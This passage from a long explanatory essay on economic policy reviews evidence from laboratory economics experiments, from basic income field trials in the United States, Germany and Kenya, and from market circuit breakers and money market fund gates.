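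These results are weaker than Sterman's. Joachim Funke listed the problems in *Microworlds Based on Linear Equation Systems* (1993). Samples were small, few researchers had repeated the studies, and any measure of a mayor's success was arbitrary, because nobody can say how much money in the town's bank account makes up for a lost job. Without a best possible result, nobody can calculate how far a bad mayor fell short. Dörner also compared only the most and least successful mayors, and some of the differences he saw may be effects of success rather than causes. A mayor whose town is thriving can stick to a plan, whereas one whose factory is failing has to deal with each new problem as it comes up.

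Intelligence tests do help predict who does well, contrary to Dörner's early claim. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, cite a later analysis that pooled many studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between general intelligence and performance. In realistic simulations like Lohhausen, the correlation was 0.34, which accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in performance.

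### Misreading how things build up

The beer on order and the population of Tanaland are both stocks, quantities that build up or run down as things flow in and out. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, argued that people misjudge stocks even when they control nothing and only have to read a chart. In the usual test, a chart shows how many people enter and leave a department store each minute, and participants have to work out when the store is fullest. A shorter version, starting with an empty store, might run as follows.

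| Minute | People entering | People leaving | People inside at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 17 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The store is fullest at the end of minute 4, the last minute in which more people enter than leave. A common mistake is to choose minute 2, when the most people enter, as if the number of people inside had to rise and fall with the flow. According to *Building Blocks of Dynamic Systems*, Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave MIT graduate students a similar task in 2000, asking them to sketch the water level in a bathtub from the flows in and out. Only 36 per cent drew it correctly.

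Economic policy involves many stocks. Public debt is one, and the yearly deficit is the flow that adds to it. A government that cuts its deficit from 6 to 3 per cent of national income is still adding to its debt, although voters may well think it has started repaying it.

Cronin and colleagues concluded that the mistake did not come from difficulty with graphs, unfamiliar settings or lack of motivation. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* disputes this, arguing that how experimenters present the problem may hide what people understand. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, which reports an experiment with 400 people, reproduced the mistake but also identified several things that changed how people answered. The mistake therefore depends partly on presentation, but it still matters for policy because newspapers and ministries often present the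 economy in just this way, as charts of flows.

### When forecasts make the price

The department store, the bathtub and Tanaland do not respond to people's expectations. To study the problem that worried Lucas, experimenters at the University of Amsterdam built markets in which the players' forecasts determined the price. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) describes a version in which 78 people formed 13 markets of six. Their only task was to predict the next price, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy.

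Some markets worked like the market for a crop. If farmers expect a high price they plant more, and the harvest drives the price down, which is negative feedback. Others worked like a market for shares, where people who expect a high price buy, and their buying pushes the price up, which is positive feedback. Cars Hommes, one of the experimenters, gives a simple pricing rule for each. Apart from small random shocks, they are:

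crop market: price = 60 − 20/21 × (average forecast − 60)

share market: price = 60 + 20/21 × (average forecast − 60)

In both markets, 60 is the only price that comes true when everyone forecasts it, and the two rules differ only in a sign. But Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, found that prices settled quickly near 60 in the crop markets, while in the share markets they tended to swing widely and stay away from 60 for long stretches.

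If everyone forecasts 70, the price in the crop market is 50.5, so the shared forecast is wrong by almost 20. In the share market, the price is 69.5, and the same forecast is wrong by only 0.5.

Now suppose the players sensibly move their forecasts halfway to the latest price. In the crop market, their next forecast is 60.2, which removes nearly all of the error in one step. In the share market, it is 69.8, and at that rate they need about 29 rounds to remove half of the error. If they instead expect the latest price change to repeat, the share price falls below 60 and swings back, and each full swing takes about 29 rounds.

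So Lucas's assumption that people forecast well can be roughly right in one market and badly wrong in another, even when the same kind of people take part. The players in the crop markets needed no special insight, because any mistake they shared lowered their earnings.

The strength of the feedback matters as well as its direction. *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games* (Sonnemans and Tuinstra, 2008) contrasts the slow share markets with games in which players try to guess a fraction, often two-thirds, of the average guess. Players usually reach the solution to those games quickly. If the share market's rule used two-thirds instead of 20/21, a shared forecast of 70 would produce a price of 66.7, an error large enough to notice.

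### Calming a laboratory economy

A central bank can weaken positive feedback in this way. Inflation partly feeds on itself, because people who expect higher prices raise their own. Suppose that inflation equals expected inflation minus half of any rise in the real interest rate, which is the interest rate less expected inflation. Suppose also that expected inflation has risen from the 2 per cent target to 4 per cent. If the bank raises its rate by the same 2 points, the real rate is unchanged and inflation is 4 per cent, as everyone predicted. If it raises the rate by 1.5 times the rise in expected inflation, as the Taylor rule prescribes, inflation is 3.5 per cent. If it raises the rate by twice the rise, inflation is 3 per cent, so a stronger response makes the error in the shared forecast larger and easier to see.

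Tiziana Assenza, Hommes and colleagues tested this in a small computerised economy where the central bank followed a rule of this type and students forecast inflation and output. When the interest rate rose only one point for each point of inflation, the economies often drifted or settled away from the target. Raising it by one and a half points brought inflation back much more reliably, although some groups went through long swings first. This is good evidence that a rule can steady people's expectations even when they are not fully rational. The response needed depends on the experimenters' equations, so a real central bank could not copy the number.

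Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, and John Morgan had Princeton students act as a central bank, setting the interest rate to keep unemployment and inflation near their targets. The students had to notice when a hidden shift in spending pushed the economy off course. They played alone and in groups of five. On average, the groups scored better than individuals and took no longer to decide, although committees are often thought to be slow. In a later experiment, groups with an appointed leader did no better than groups without one. Recognising a change and responding to it is easier than running Sterman's simulated industry, but it is close to what central bankers do, and real committees also have trained staff.

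### Practice, small stakes and fixed rules

Some people play these games much better than others. In *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure*, Bakken (1989) used an investment game similar to Sterman's and found that high scorers wrote about where the system was heading, while low scorers were less likely to think ahead.

Funke gave 32 students an unfamiliar simulated system. Half experimented with it, and each of the others watched the results of a partner's experiments. Those who had experimented controlled the system better afterwards, although they could explain less about how it worked. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each group had only 16 students and the statistical test was lenient. It fits the view that policymakers learn more from trying things on a small scale than from studying records. In one experiment that Dörner and Funke cite, formal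 training improved what people knew about a system but not how well they controlled it. They conclude that only specific feedback on performance helps.

Most of the people in these experiments were students, who have never run a factory or a ministry. Sterman also tested economists and company presidents, which partly answers that objection, but a company president playing a game has no planning department and, in the beer game, cannot telephone the supplier. The stakes were also small, with beer game players each betting a dollar for the chance to win about four. Sterman points to other experiments in which larger rewards did not improve decisions and sometimes made them worse. But in real markets, unlike in a 90-minute game, firms that keep making the same mistake can go bankrupt, so the managers who remain may be better than the average player.

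The rules of a laboratory economy also stay fixed during play. That should make learning easier than in real life, so the poor results are more worrying. But because the rules are fixed, these experiments cannot test the part of Lucas's argument about a change of regime, or Kydland and Prescott's worry about broken promises. When a computer sets interest rates by formula, elections cannot influence policy, and players cannot lobby the experimenter to change the formula.

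## Field trials: basic income and other policies tested on real households

Engineers can test an elevator's safety gear before anyone relies on it. Researchers can likewise test a basic income by paying some randomly chosen people and comparing them with others who get little or nothing. Unlike players of the beer game, these people have real rent to pay and live with the policy for years. Researchers have run dozens of such trials in rich and poor countries.

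### Two trials in rich countries

OpenResearch, an American non-profit organisation, ran the most thorough recent trial in the United States. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) describes the results. From November 2020 to October 2023, charities in Texas and Illinois paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes, without conditions, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. The larger payment raised the average household's income by 40 per cent.

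A similar German trial began in 2021, funded by around 140,000 private donors, according to the *Basic Income Pilot Project* page of DIW Berlin, the research institute that helped run it. More than two million people applied. The researchers chose people who lived alone on below-average incomes and gave some of them €1,200 a month for three years. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, studied how the money affected work. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025, updated March 2026), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, looked at how people felt.

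| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 107 |
| Comparison group | 2,000 | 1,580 |
| Ages | 21 to 40 | 21 to 40 |
| Change in share of people working | down 4.1 percentage points | none found |
| Change in weekly hours | down 1 to 2 | down 1.3 |
| Tax revenue lost for each 100 paid out | 4 | 7.5 |
| Well-being | better in the first year only | better throughout, and 18 months after the payments ended |

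People did work less when they received cash, but only moderately. For every dollar an American household received, it earned about 28 cents less, leaving it about 72 cents better off. The drop was partly due to recipients' partners, who also cut their hours. People spent most of the extra time on leisure, with no measurable increase in childcare.

The German trial was too small to contradict the American one on employment, despite the apparent conflict. With 107 recipients, the true effect could be as much as 5 points in either direction, a range that includes the American fall of 4.1 points. Hours changed by almost the same amount in both countries, though the German figure is self-reported. The estimate of lost tax is uncertain enough that the real loss might be zero.

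The American trial gives little support to Santens's hopes about job-hunting and risk-taking. Spells without work averaged 7.8 months in the comparison group, and the payments lengthened them by 0.8 months. Recipients were choosier and applied for fewer jobs, but the jobs they got were no better, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients said they were more willing to take financial risks, but they were no more likely to start a business.

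The evidence on security is better, at least in Germany. Recipients there slept longer, spent more time with friends and felt more in control of their lives. Their life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical person above about two-thirds of the comparison group. In the United States, gains in well-being and mental health faded after the first year, even though the American recipients were poorer and so might have been expected to benefit more.

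Bohmann and colleagues suspect that sharing explains the difference. The American payment went to households averaging three people, or about $333 each, whereas every German recipient controlled the whole €1,200. Germany also has near-universal health insurance and more generous benefits, so less of the money had to go on emergencies. The Germans saved about a third of it, or roughly €14,400 over three years, which may be why they still felt better 18 months after the payments stopped. If so, the payments gave them what Santens calls redundancy, which the Americans lacked because they spent nearly everything as it came in. But nobody has tested the sharing explanation by paying German couples or Americans who live alone.

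### Small pilots and old trials

American cities and charities have run many more pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a paper from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, counts 122 between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 that chose recipients at random and published results on employment, the share of people working rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. In the four largest, which had more than half of all the recipients, it fell by 3.2 points.

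The larger trials deserve more weight. The median pilot had 151 recipients, and the median comparison group had 175 people. If about half of each group would have been working anyway, chance alone shifts the measured effect by more than 5.6 points in roughly one trial out of three. An effect of 3 or 4 points in either direction is hard to detect in such a trial. The estimates ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, and much of that spread must be noise. In the average trial, 37 per cent of people also stopped answering surveys. Some pilots counted unpaid caregivers as employed.

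A large, careful trial can still publish wrong results. Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, the American and Canadian governments tested a negative income tax, which pays a guaranteed amount to a family with no earnings and reduces it by a set share of whatever the family earns. Textbooks reported that most of these trials barely affected work, and that the one in Seattle and Denver broke up marriages. The marriage finding hurt the policy's chances in Congress.

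Chris Riddell and Craig Riddell have re-examined the records for two-parent families. Dolan (2026), in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments*, reports that they found undigitised paper files in a Winnipeg archive and restored families whom the original analysts had left out. In New Jersey, those analysts had discarded about half of the 1,357 families. With the better data, the Riddells found that the payments reduced working hours far more than economists had believed, caused no rise in divorce, and made marriages happier. Economists had relied on the old conclusions about work and divorce for about forty years.

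The 1970s trials also reduced payments as recipients earned more, which the recent American trials did not. Recipients in the 1970s therefore had two reasons to work less: they had more money, and they kept less of each dollar they earned. OpenResearch's recipients had only the first reason. A basic income combined with a tax of 50 cents on each dollar earned leaves a poor family with exactly as much money as a negative income tax that shrinks by 50 cents per dollar, so the modest reaction of OpenResearch's recipients may understate how people would respond to a basic income that taxes them to help pay for it.

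### How long people expect the money to last

Every trial has an end date. If Lucas was right about expectations, this skews the results, but the direction is hard to guess. Someone who knows the money will stop in three years has good reason to keep a job that would be hard to get back, so a trial might understate how much people would cut their work under a permanent policy. But a temporary negative income tax also means that people lose less income by taking time off while it lasts, so they may take more of it then, much as Lucas's firms hurry to buy machines before a tax credit ends.

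OpenResearch's recipients did not plan far ahead. Standard theory predicts that people who receive $1,000 a month for three years will save about 90 per cent of it to spend over the rest of their lives, and so spend only about $95 a month more than the comparison group. The recipients' extra spending was many times that, so it may be a fair guide to spending under a longer programme, even if their decisions about work are not a fair guide to work under one.

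Marx (2024), in *Basic Income Advocates, Sober Up*, describes a better test of permanence, a Belgian lottery that pays winners €1,000 a month for life. He and a colleague interviewed about 80 winners. Almost none had stopped working, and only a few had cut their hours. Many said they worried less about the future, as Santens would predict. But the sample is small, and the winners lived among people who still went to work. A Finnish trial gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years. It had small effects on employment, and recipients reported greater security. Marx makes the same point about this trial, since a temporary scheme for a few people does not change the social pressure to have a job.

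The most direct evidence comes from rural Kenya, where GiveDirectly, an American charity, is paying every adult in some villages for twelve years. Each adult gets about $22.50 a month, which Michigan Public (2023) put at $50, apparently to adjust for lower Kenyan prices. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, compared these villages with some where adults got the same monthly payment for only two years and others where households got the two-year total as a lump sum. Two of the researchers were unpaid directors of the charity. The research team surveyed people shortly before the two-year payments ended, when adults in all three groups had received about the same amount.

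People who expected ten more years of payments had done more with the money than those who expected the payments to stop. In the twelve-year villages, the number of businesses outside farming rose by a quarter and their net revenue nearly doubled. The two-year payments had clearly smaller effects, while the lump sum worked about as well as the twelve-year promise. Banerjee and colleagues think the results differed because starting a business takes a large sum at once. A woman whose payments are about to end needs to save some of the money, so she can put less into stock for a shop than a woman who knows that next year's payment will cover her food.

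This helps Santens's case, since it suggests that a short trial can understate the benefits of a permanent income. It also confirms that the effects of the same payments depend on what people expect to happen afterward, so a government cannot infer the effect of a permanent scheme from a two-year trial.

Total work did not fall in the Kenyan villages, where people spent fewer hours working on other people's farms and more in their own businesses. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, quotes a review of 115 studies of cash payments in poorer countries, which found that people worked more on average. Where many people lack the money for a sewing machine or a cow, cash lets them start working for themselves, but it is less likely to do that in Dallas.

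### The tax bill

Recipients in all these trials got money from outside, whether from donors, governments or a lottery, and nobody's taxes rose because of it. In a national scheme, taxpayers would have to find the money. The economist James Tobin reduced the arithmetic to one line:

average tax rate = basic income as a percentage of income per head + 25

The 25 stands for government spending on everything else, such as schools, hospitals and defence, which is about a quarter of national income in a typical rich country. A basic income of 25 per cent of income per head therefore needs an average tax rate of 50 per cent, and one of 40 per cent needs a rate of 65 per cent. Santens's $1,000 a month is roughly 13 per cent of American income per head, so paying it to everyone, children included, would need a rate of about 38 per cent. American governments now collect a little over a quarter of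 national income in tax. The formula also assumes that the basic income replaces every pension and benefit, but many retired Americans receive more than $1,000 a month.

In *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, a reply to a newspaper columnist, Santens argues that the gross cost is misleading because most people would pay back much or all of their basic income in tax. He cites an estimate by Karl Widerquist and Jack Rossbach that a basic income of $16,000 a year for each adult and $8,000 for each child would have a net cost of about 2 per cent of national income.

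Suppose a country has two people, Ann, who earns nothing, and Ben, who earns $64,000. Each gets a basic income of $16,000, funded by a 50 per cent tax on Ben's earnings. The gross cost is $32,000, half of national income. But Ben gets $16,000 of his own money back, so the net transfer is the $16,000 that goes to Ann, a quarter of national income. Santens is right that the net figure better measures how much poorer taxpayers become.

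Yet Ben still keeps only 50 cents of the next dollar he earns, which is what matters when he decides whether to work another shift. In the estimate Santens cites, people also lose 50 cents of each dollar they earn until their basic income is used up. That is over four times the rate implied by the example in his engineering essay. However the accounting is done, a low rate spreads the payment far up the income scale and makes it expensive, while a high rate lowers the net cost but gives poor people less reason to earn.

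Tobin's formula also leaves out people's reactions. Suppose a 50 per cent tax shrinks national income by 5 per cent. The payments and the schools still cost as much as before, so the rate has to rise to 52.6 per cent, which may shrink income a little more. This positive feedback settles down if each round is smaller than the last, but none of the cash trials can measure it.

### Prices and wages

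A payment to 1,000 people scattered over two states has no effect on rents in Chicago, but landlords might well charge more if every tenant in the city received it. To estimate such economy-wide effects, meaning changes in prices, wages and taxes that appear only when a policy covers a whole market, researchers have to pay whole communities or build a model.

Dennis Egger, Edward Miguel and colleagues worked with GiveDirectly to test cash payments in 653 villages in western Kenya. They chose about half the villages at random, and more than 10,000 poor households there each received a one-off payment of about $1,000. The researchers also varied how many villages in each small area were chosen, so that some areas got far more money than others. This let them check whether people who received nothing gained or lost from living near recipients.

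Households without a payment also ended up spending more, because the recipients bought from local businesses whose owners and workers then had more to spend. Each dollar handed out led to about $2.50 of economic activity, over 30 months according to Knight (2026) in *The World’s Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*. For example, if people spend 71 cents of every extra dollar locally, the sellers who receive those 71 cents spend 50 of them, the next sellers spend 36, and so on, for a total of about $2.45. Prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent on average, probably because shopkeepers and grain millers had spare time and could serve more customers without charging more.

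This result counts against the prediction that a basic income would cause runaway inflation, but the money came from abroad. If Kenyan taxpayers had supplied it, they would have spent less while recipients spent more, and the gain would have been the difference. In an economy with little idle capacity, the extra spending would also raise prices more.

In the twelve-year trial, Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices, though they could not rule out a meaningful one. Wages in farming and construction rose. People cannot make more land, and households' own estimates of what theirs was worth rose by more than all the money they had received, although they had not bought any. Some of this increase reflects new buildings, and some probably reflects a belief that the village had become a better place to live. Kenyan villagers mostly own the land they live on, so they kept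 the gain, whereas in a city where most people rent it would go to landlords.

Ncube (2026), in *The World's Largest No-Strings Cash Experiment Is Paying Out in Malawi*, reports on a larger test, in which GiveDirectly is giving about 230,000 adults in Malawi roughly $700 each. Knight equates that sum to a year of the country's output per person. Payments on that scale could affect prices across whole districts.

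The closest thing to such a test in a rich country was in Dauphin, a small town in Manitoba where every resident could claim a negative income tax in the 1970s. Marx summarises research by David Calnitsky, who found that participation in work fell by 11.3 percentage points, nearly three times the fall in OpenResearch's trial, and that employers seem to have raised wages to attract staff. The fall may have been larger partly because the payment shrank as people earned more. People may also have found it easier to stay at home when their neighbours did too, an effect that a trial of scattered individuals would miss.

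Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández simulated a basic income in a model of the American economy in which people work, save, pay taxes and invest in their children's skills over several generations. The payment was set at the poverty line and funded by higher taxes. In the model, most adults alive when the policy begins would vote for it, especially older workers without degrees, but everyone born later would be worse off. Higher taxes make education less rewarding, so parents invest less in their children, the next generation earns less, and tax rates have to rise again to cover the same payment.

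The model includes the taxes, wages and time that the trials leave out. OpenResearch's finding that recipients spent slightly more on education does not contradict it, because no one in that trial faced a higher tax rate. But the model's result depends on how strongly parents would respond to taxes that no American government has imposed. Daruich and Fernández could only estimate that response from behaviour under the present system, which is the sort of extrapolation Lucas warned about. Their finding is a reason to monitor children's education under any permanent scheme, but it is a poor basis for predicting how large the loss would be.

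### When a government takes over

A policy that works in a trial may fail when someone else runs it. After trials found that extra teachers on short contracts raised pupils' test scores, the Kenyan government decided to hire 18,000 of them. Tessa Bold and colleagues tested the policy as the hiring began. A charity employed the teachers in some schools and the government employed them in others, on identical contracts. Pupils taught by the charity's teachers learned more than pupils in schools without an extra teacher, but those taught by the government's teachers did no better.

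Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The reform met political and bureaucratic opposition, payments ran late, and teachers who worked for the government understood the same contract differently. A short contract motivates a teacher who thinks she will lose her job for bad work, but not one who expects the union to make the job permanent. An elevator brake works the same whichever company owns the building, but the contract's effect depended partly on what people believed about the employer.

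A policy can also disappoint because its effect in practice is smaller than published studies suggest. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos studied nudges, small changes such as a reminder letter or a simpler form that encourage people to do something without forcing them. In academic journals, the average nudge increased the share of people who took the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American teams that run nudges for government agencies, covering 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points.

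About 70 per cent of the gap came from selective publication of small trials. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and a trial the size of the median basic income pilot can produce one only if it measures an effect of about 11 points or more. If the true effect is 2 points, a trial that small reaches significance only by overestimating the effect by chance. The nudges still worked, and a gain of 1.4 points from a cheap letter is worth having, but a government that budgeted for 8.7 would have been badly wrong. Corinth and Mayhew found published results for only 52 of their 122 pilots, so selective publication may also distort the average of the small pilots, which is already noisy.

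### The case for a simple payment

A cash payment can fail in fewer ways than a teacher's contract, because the recipients don't have to do anything and a government that already pays pensions knows how to send money every month. Some writers also argue that the economy's complexity, which Borders gives as a reason to leave it alone, is a reason to prefer a basic income to more detailed schemes. Lehto's *Complex Adaptation and Permissionless Innovation* makes this case at length, drawing on Hayek, who supported a guaranteed minimum income.

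If officials cannot know each household's circumstances, they will make mistakes when deciding who deserves help and what for. A universal payment does not require that knowledge. It treats everyone alike, people can understand it, and it leaves them free to try things no official would have thought of. Lehto compares good government to gardening, as Hayek did, and thinks a basic income would provide the growing conditions. He adds that the design would need to be adjusted through many local experiments as circumstances change.

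This is a better use of Hayek than Borders's because it distinguishes between kinds of policy instead of ruling them all out. But officials need less information to apply a simple rule because the rule ignores differences between people, and some of those differences matter. A person who uses a wheelchair needs more money than one who does not, and someone who rents in Paris needs more than someone who owns a house in the countryside.

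Marx describes simulations by James Browne and Herwig Immervoll that replaced most benefits for people below pension age in Britain, Finland, France and Italy with a basic income set at each country's existing minimum income. The scheme nearly paid for itself in Finland, France and Italy, but would have required large tax rises in Britain. Poverty fell only in Italy, where the old system had favoured better-off people. It rose in the other three countries because the flat payment was lower than what many sick, disabled and unemployed people had been getting.

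The simulations leave out changes in behaviour, so they show only the immediate effects of the reform. Some people might later find work, since they would no longer lose their benefits by doing so. For countries whose benefits already work fairly well, Marx would consider only a smaller payment added to the existing benefits. That would protect disabled people from losing out, but it would keep most of the application forms that Santens and Lehto want to abolish.

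## Safety devices in financial markets: what happened when they were used

No government has built Santens's safety system for a whole country, but regulators have fitted automatic brakes to entire financial markets, and several of these brakes have been through crises. The designers of the brakes assumed that a market, like an elevator car, is safer once it has stopped, and that investors would not behave differently because the brake was there.

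### China's four-day circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far in one day. China adopted one after the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45 per cent in three months of 2015. From 1 January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the index from the previous day's close paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day.

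Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5 per cent by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7 per cent. On 7 January, they report, it fell 5 per cent in the first 12 minutes and was down 7 per cent about one minute after the pause, so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, the regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying that it had amplified the market's swings.

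A spokesman for the regulator, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), said that the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. That seems fair. China's currency was falling that week, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shares also kept falling that month after the breaker was suspended. But none of this explains why the index fell the last two percentage points so quickly on both days.

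The two lines were so close together that, after the first pause, investors knew a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. The United States had already had this problem, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which American stock exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms. On 27 October 1997 a fall of 4.54 per cent in the Dow Jones index stopped trading for half an hour. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the index had reached the second line, which closed the market for the day. Officials concluded that the lines were too low and too close together. The exchanges had also set them in index points, so each line became a smaller percentage fall as share prices rose. In 1988 the first line was 12 per cent below the previous close. By 1997 it was less than 5 per cent below, even though the exchanges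 had moved it from 250 points to 350.

### Why investors sell before a halt

The magnet effect is the tendency of a circuit breaker to pull prices towards the level that triggers it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain it with a model of investors who disagree about what shares are worth. The optimists borrow to buy more shares, and they can tolerate the risk only while they are able to sell some if prices fall. A trading halt would stop them selling, so they sell before it happens.

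In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) worked out how a trading halt affects the price. Normally the price is the average of optimists' and pessimists' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If optimists value the market at 100 and hold 90 per cent of the wealth, and pessimists value it at 80, the price is 98. When trading stops, optimists can no longer hold shares with borrowed money, so the price has to fall to the 80 that pessimists will pay. If the two groups were equally rich, the price would fall only from 90 to 80. The breaker therefore lowers the price most when pessimists hold little of the wealth, which is when a regulator would least expect it.

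In line with the Lucas critique, the same draft warns that a regulator who sets the trigger by counting how often prices fell that far before there was a breaker will underestimate how often the breaker will go off.

The 2017 draft concluded that circuit breakers make investors worse off because they stop people from sharing risk. The published paper concludes that they harm investors if most trading is done to share risk, as when a retired couple sells stock to someone younger, but can help if most of it is irrational speculation. The balance between these two kinds of trading is hard to measure during a crash.

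Chen and colleagues tested the model on trades from 2013 to 2020 in futures on the S&P 500, the main index of American shares. Futures are contracts to buy or sell later at a price fixed now. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market neared the circuit breaker's trigger, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. Some of this would have happened without a breaker, because the index nears the trigger only on days that are already bad for the market.

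Jian and colleagues dealt with that problem by comparing China's four days under the breaker with the ten trading days before it. In most respects they found no magnet effect. As the index neared the threshold, a further fall became no more likely and ordinary volatility did not rise. But sudden price jumps became more likely, and nearness to the threshold had no such effect before the breaker existed. More people wanted to trade immediately, while the number of standing offers to trade with them stayed about the same. The increase in jumps supports the magnet effect, but the evidence covers only four days of trading.

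*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. Most concern limits on single shares, often in Asia. Two examined China's circuit breaker in 2016, and only one found the effect. The evidence is stronger for shares than for futures, where a few studies found that traders became more cautious near the limit.

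### Four halts in March 2020

The present American rule pauses trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, pauses it again at 13 per cent, and closes the market at 20 per cent. It first halted trading on 9 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and did so again on 12, 16 and 18 March. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The index fell further on all four days, to lows 8 to 12.2 per cent below the previous close, but never reached the 13 per cent threshold. The group took this as evidence that the threshold did not draw prices towards it.

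The group's members run or trade on the markets it was judging, and it had no similar market without a circuit breaker for comparison. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second. Bad news had arrived overnight, so investors hardly had time to fear the halt.

Independent evidence is mixed. *Circuit breakers and market quality* reports that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect, and that trading became cheaper afterwards. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, by contrast, thought that prices had fallen faster as they approached the 7 per cent line. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices swung more right after each reopening, but that buyers returned to the shares that had fallen most. Chen saw no obvious signs of the market malfunctioning before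 the halts, and suspects that it would have been fine without them.

South Korea has used its circuit breaker far more often. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), a fall of 8 per cent stops trading for 20 minutes, after which a ten-minute auction sets a single price for each share. On 6 November the exchange halted trading three minutes after it opened, its tenth use of a circuit breaker that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

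| Market | First pause | Second pause | Closes for the day | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | none | 7% | closed on two of four days |
| United States, since 2013 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20% | four first pauses in 2020, nothing further |
| South Korea, 2026 | 8%, 20 minutes | 15%, 20 minutes | 20% | ten halts by 6 November |

The gap between the first pause and the closure is two percentage points in China's rule, 13 in the American rule and 12 in the Korean rule. China's narrow gap may be the main reason its breaker failed so badly, although three countries are too few to prove it.

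Halting a market is less safe than stopping an elevator, because news keeps changing the value of shares that people still own. They may also owe money that day. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied American share futures and found that simple circuit-breaker rules can delay prices from reflecting news, and that prices then tend to overshoot. These problems are small over 15 minutes but can be serious overnight.

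Very short pauses have the best record. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes. During the fall, an automatic rule on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon afterwards, and official investigators thought the pause had given buyers time to return.

Some kind of trading halt may be unavoidable in a crash. On 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6 per cent, many brokers stopped answering their telephones. The official inquiry, led by Nicholas Brady, argued that planned circuit breakers were better than the "unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure."

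American exchanges also test their market-wide circuit breakers four times a year, according to the MWCB Working Group, and a 2022 Securities and Exchange Commission document describes rules that require them to report on every real halt. The tests check that thousands of computers stop and restart trading on command, but nobody can test how frightened investors will behave in the minutes before a halt.

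### Gates on money market funds

A money market fund collects cash from savers and companies and lends it for short periods. Investors treat their shares almost like bank deposits, although no government insures them. "Prime" funds lend to banks and companies, while government funds hold almost entirely government debt. In September 2008 a prime fund had to write off loans to the failed bank Lehman Brothers, and within days investors withdrew more than $300 billion from prime funds.

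The SEC responded in 2014 by letting prime funds restrict withdrawals when their weekly liquid assets (cash and holdings they could turn into cash within a week) fell below 30 per cent of the total. A fund could then charge investors a fee of up to 2 per cent to withdraw, or impose what economists call a gate, blocking withdrawals for up to ten working days. Several economists warned at the time that investors would try to withdraw before a gate could close.

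In March 2020, companies and other institutions withdrew about $96 billion from American prime money market funds in two weeks, around 30 per cent of the total. No fund closed its gate to stop withdrawals. Cipriani and La Spada (2020), in *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, asked whether the possibility of gates closing had made the withdrawals worse.

Investors withdrew money faster from funds whose liquid assets were closer to the 30 per cent line. For every 10 percentage points less in liquid assets, a fund lost an extra 1.1 per cent of its money each day, or about 20 per cent over the 20 days of the run. Withdrawals themselves use up liquid assets, so this comparison uses each fund's holdings in the last quarter of 2019, before the panic. Half of the funds had between 40 and 44 per cent in liquid assets, so most had little room above 30.

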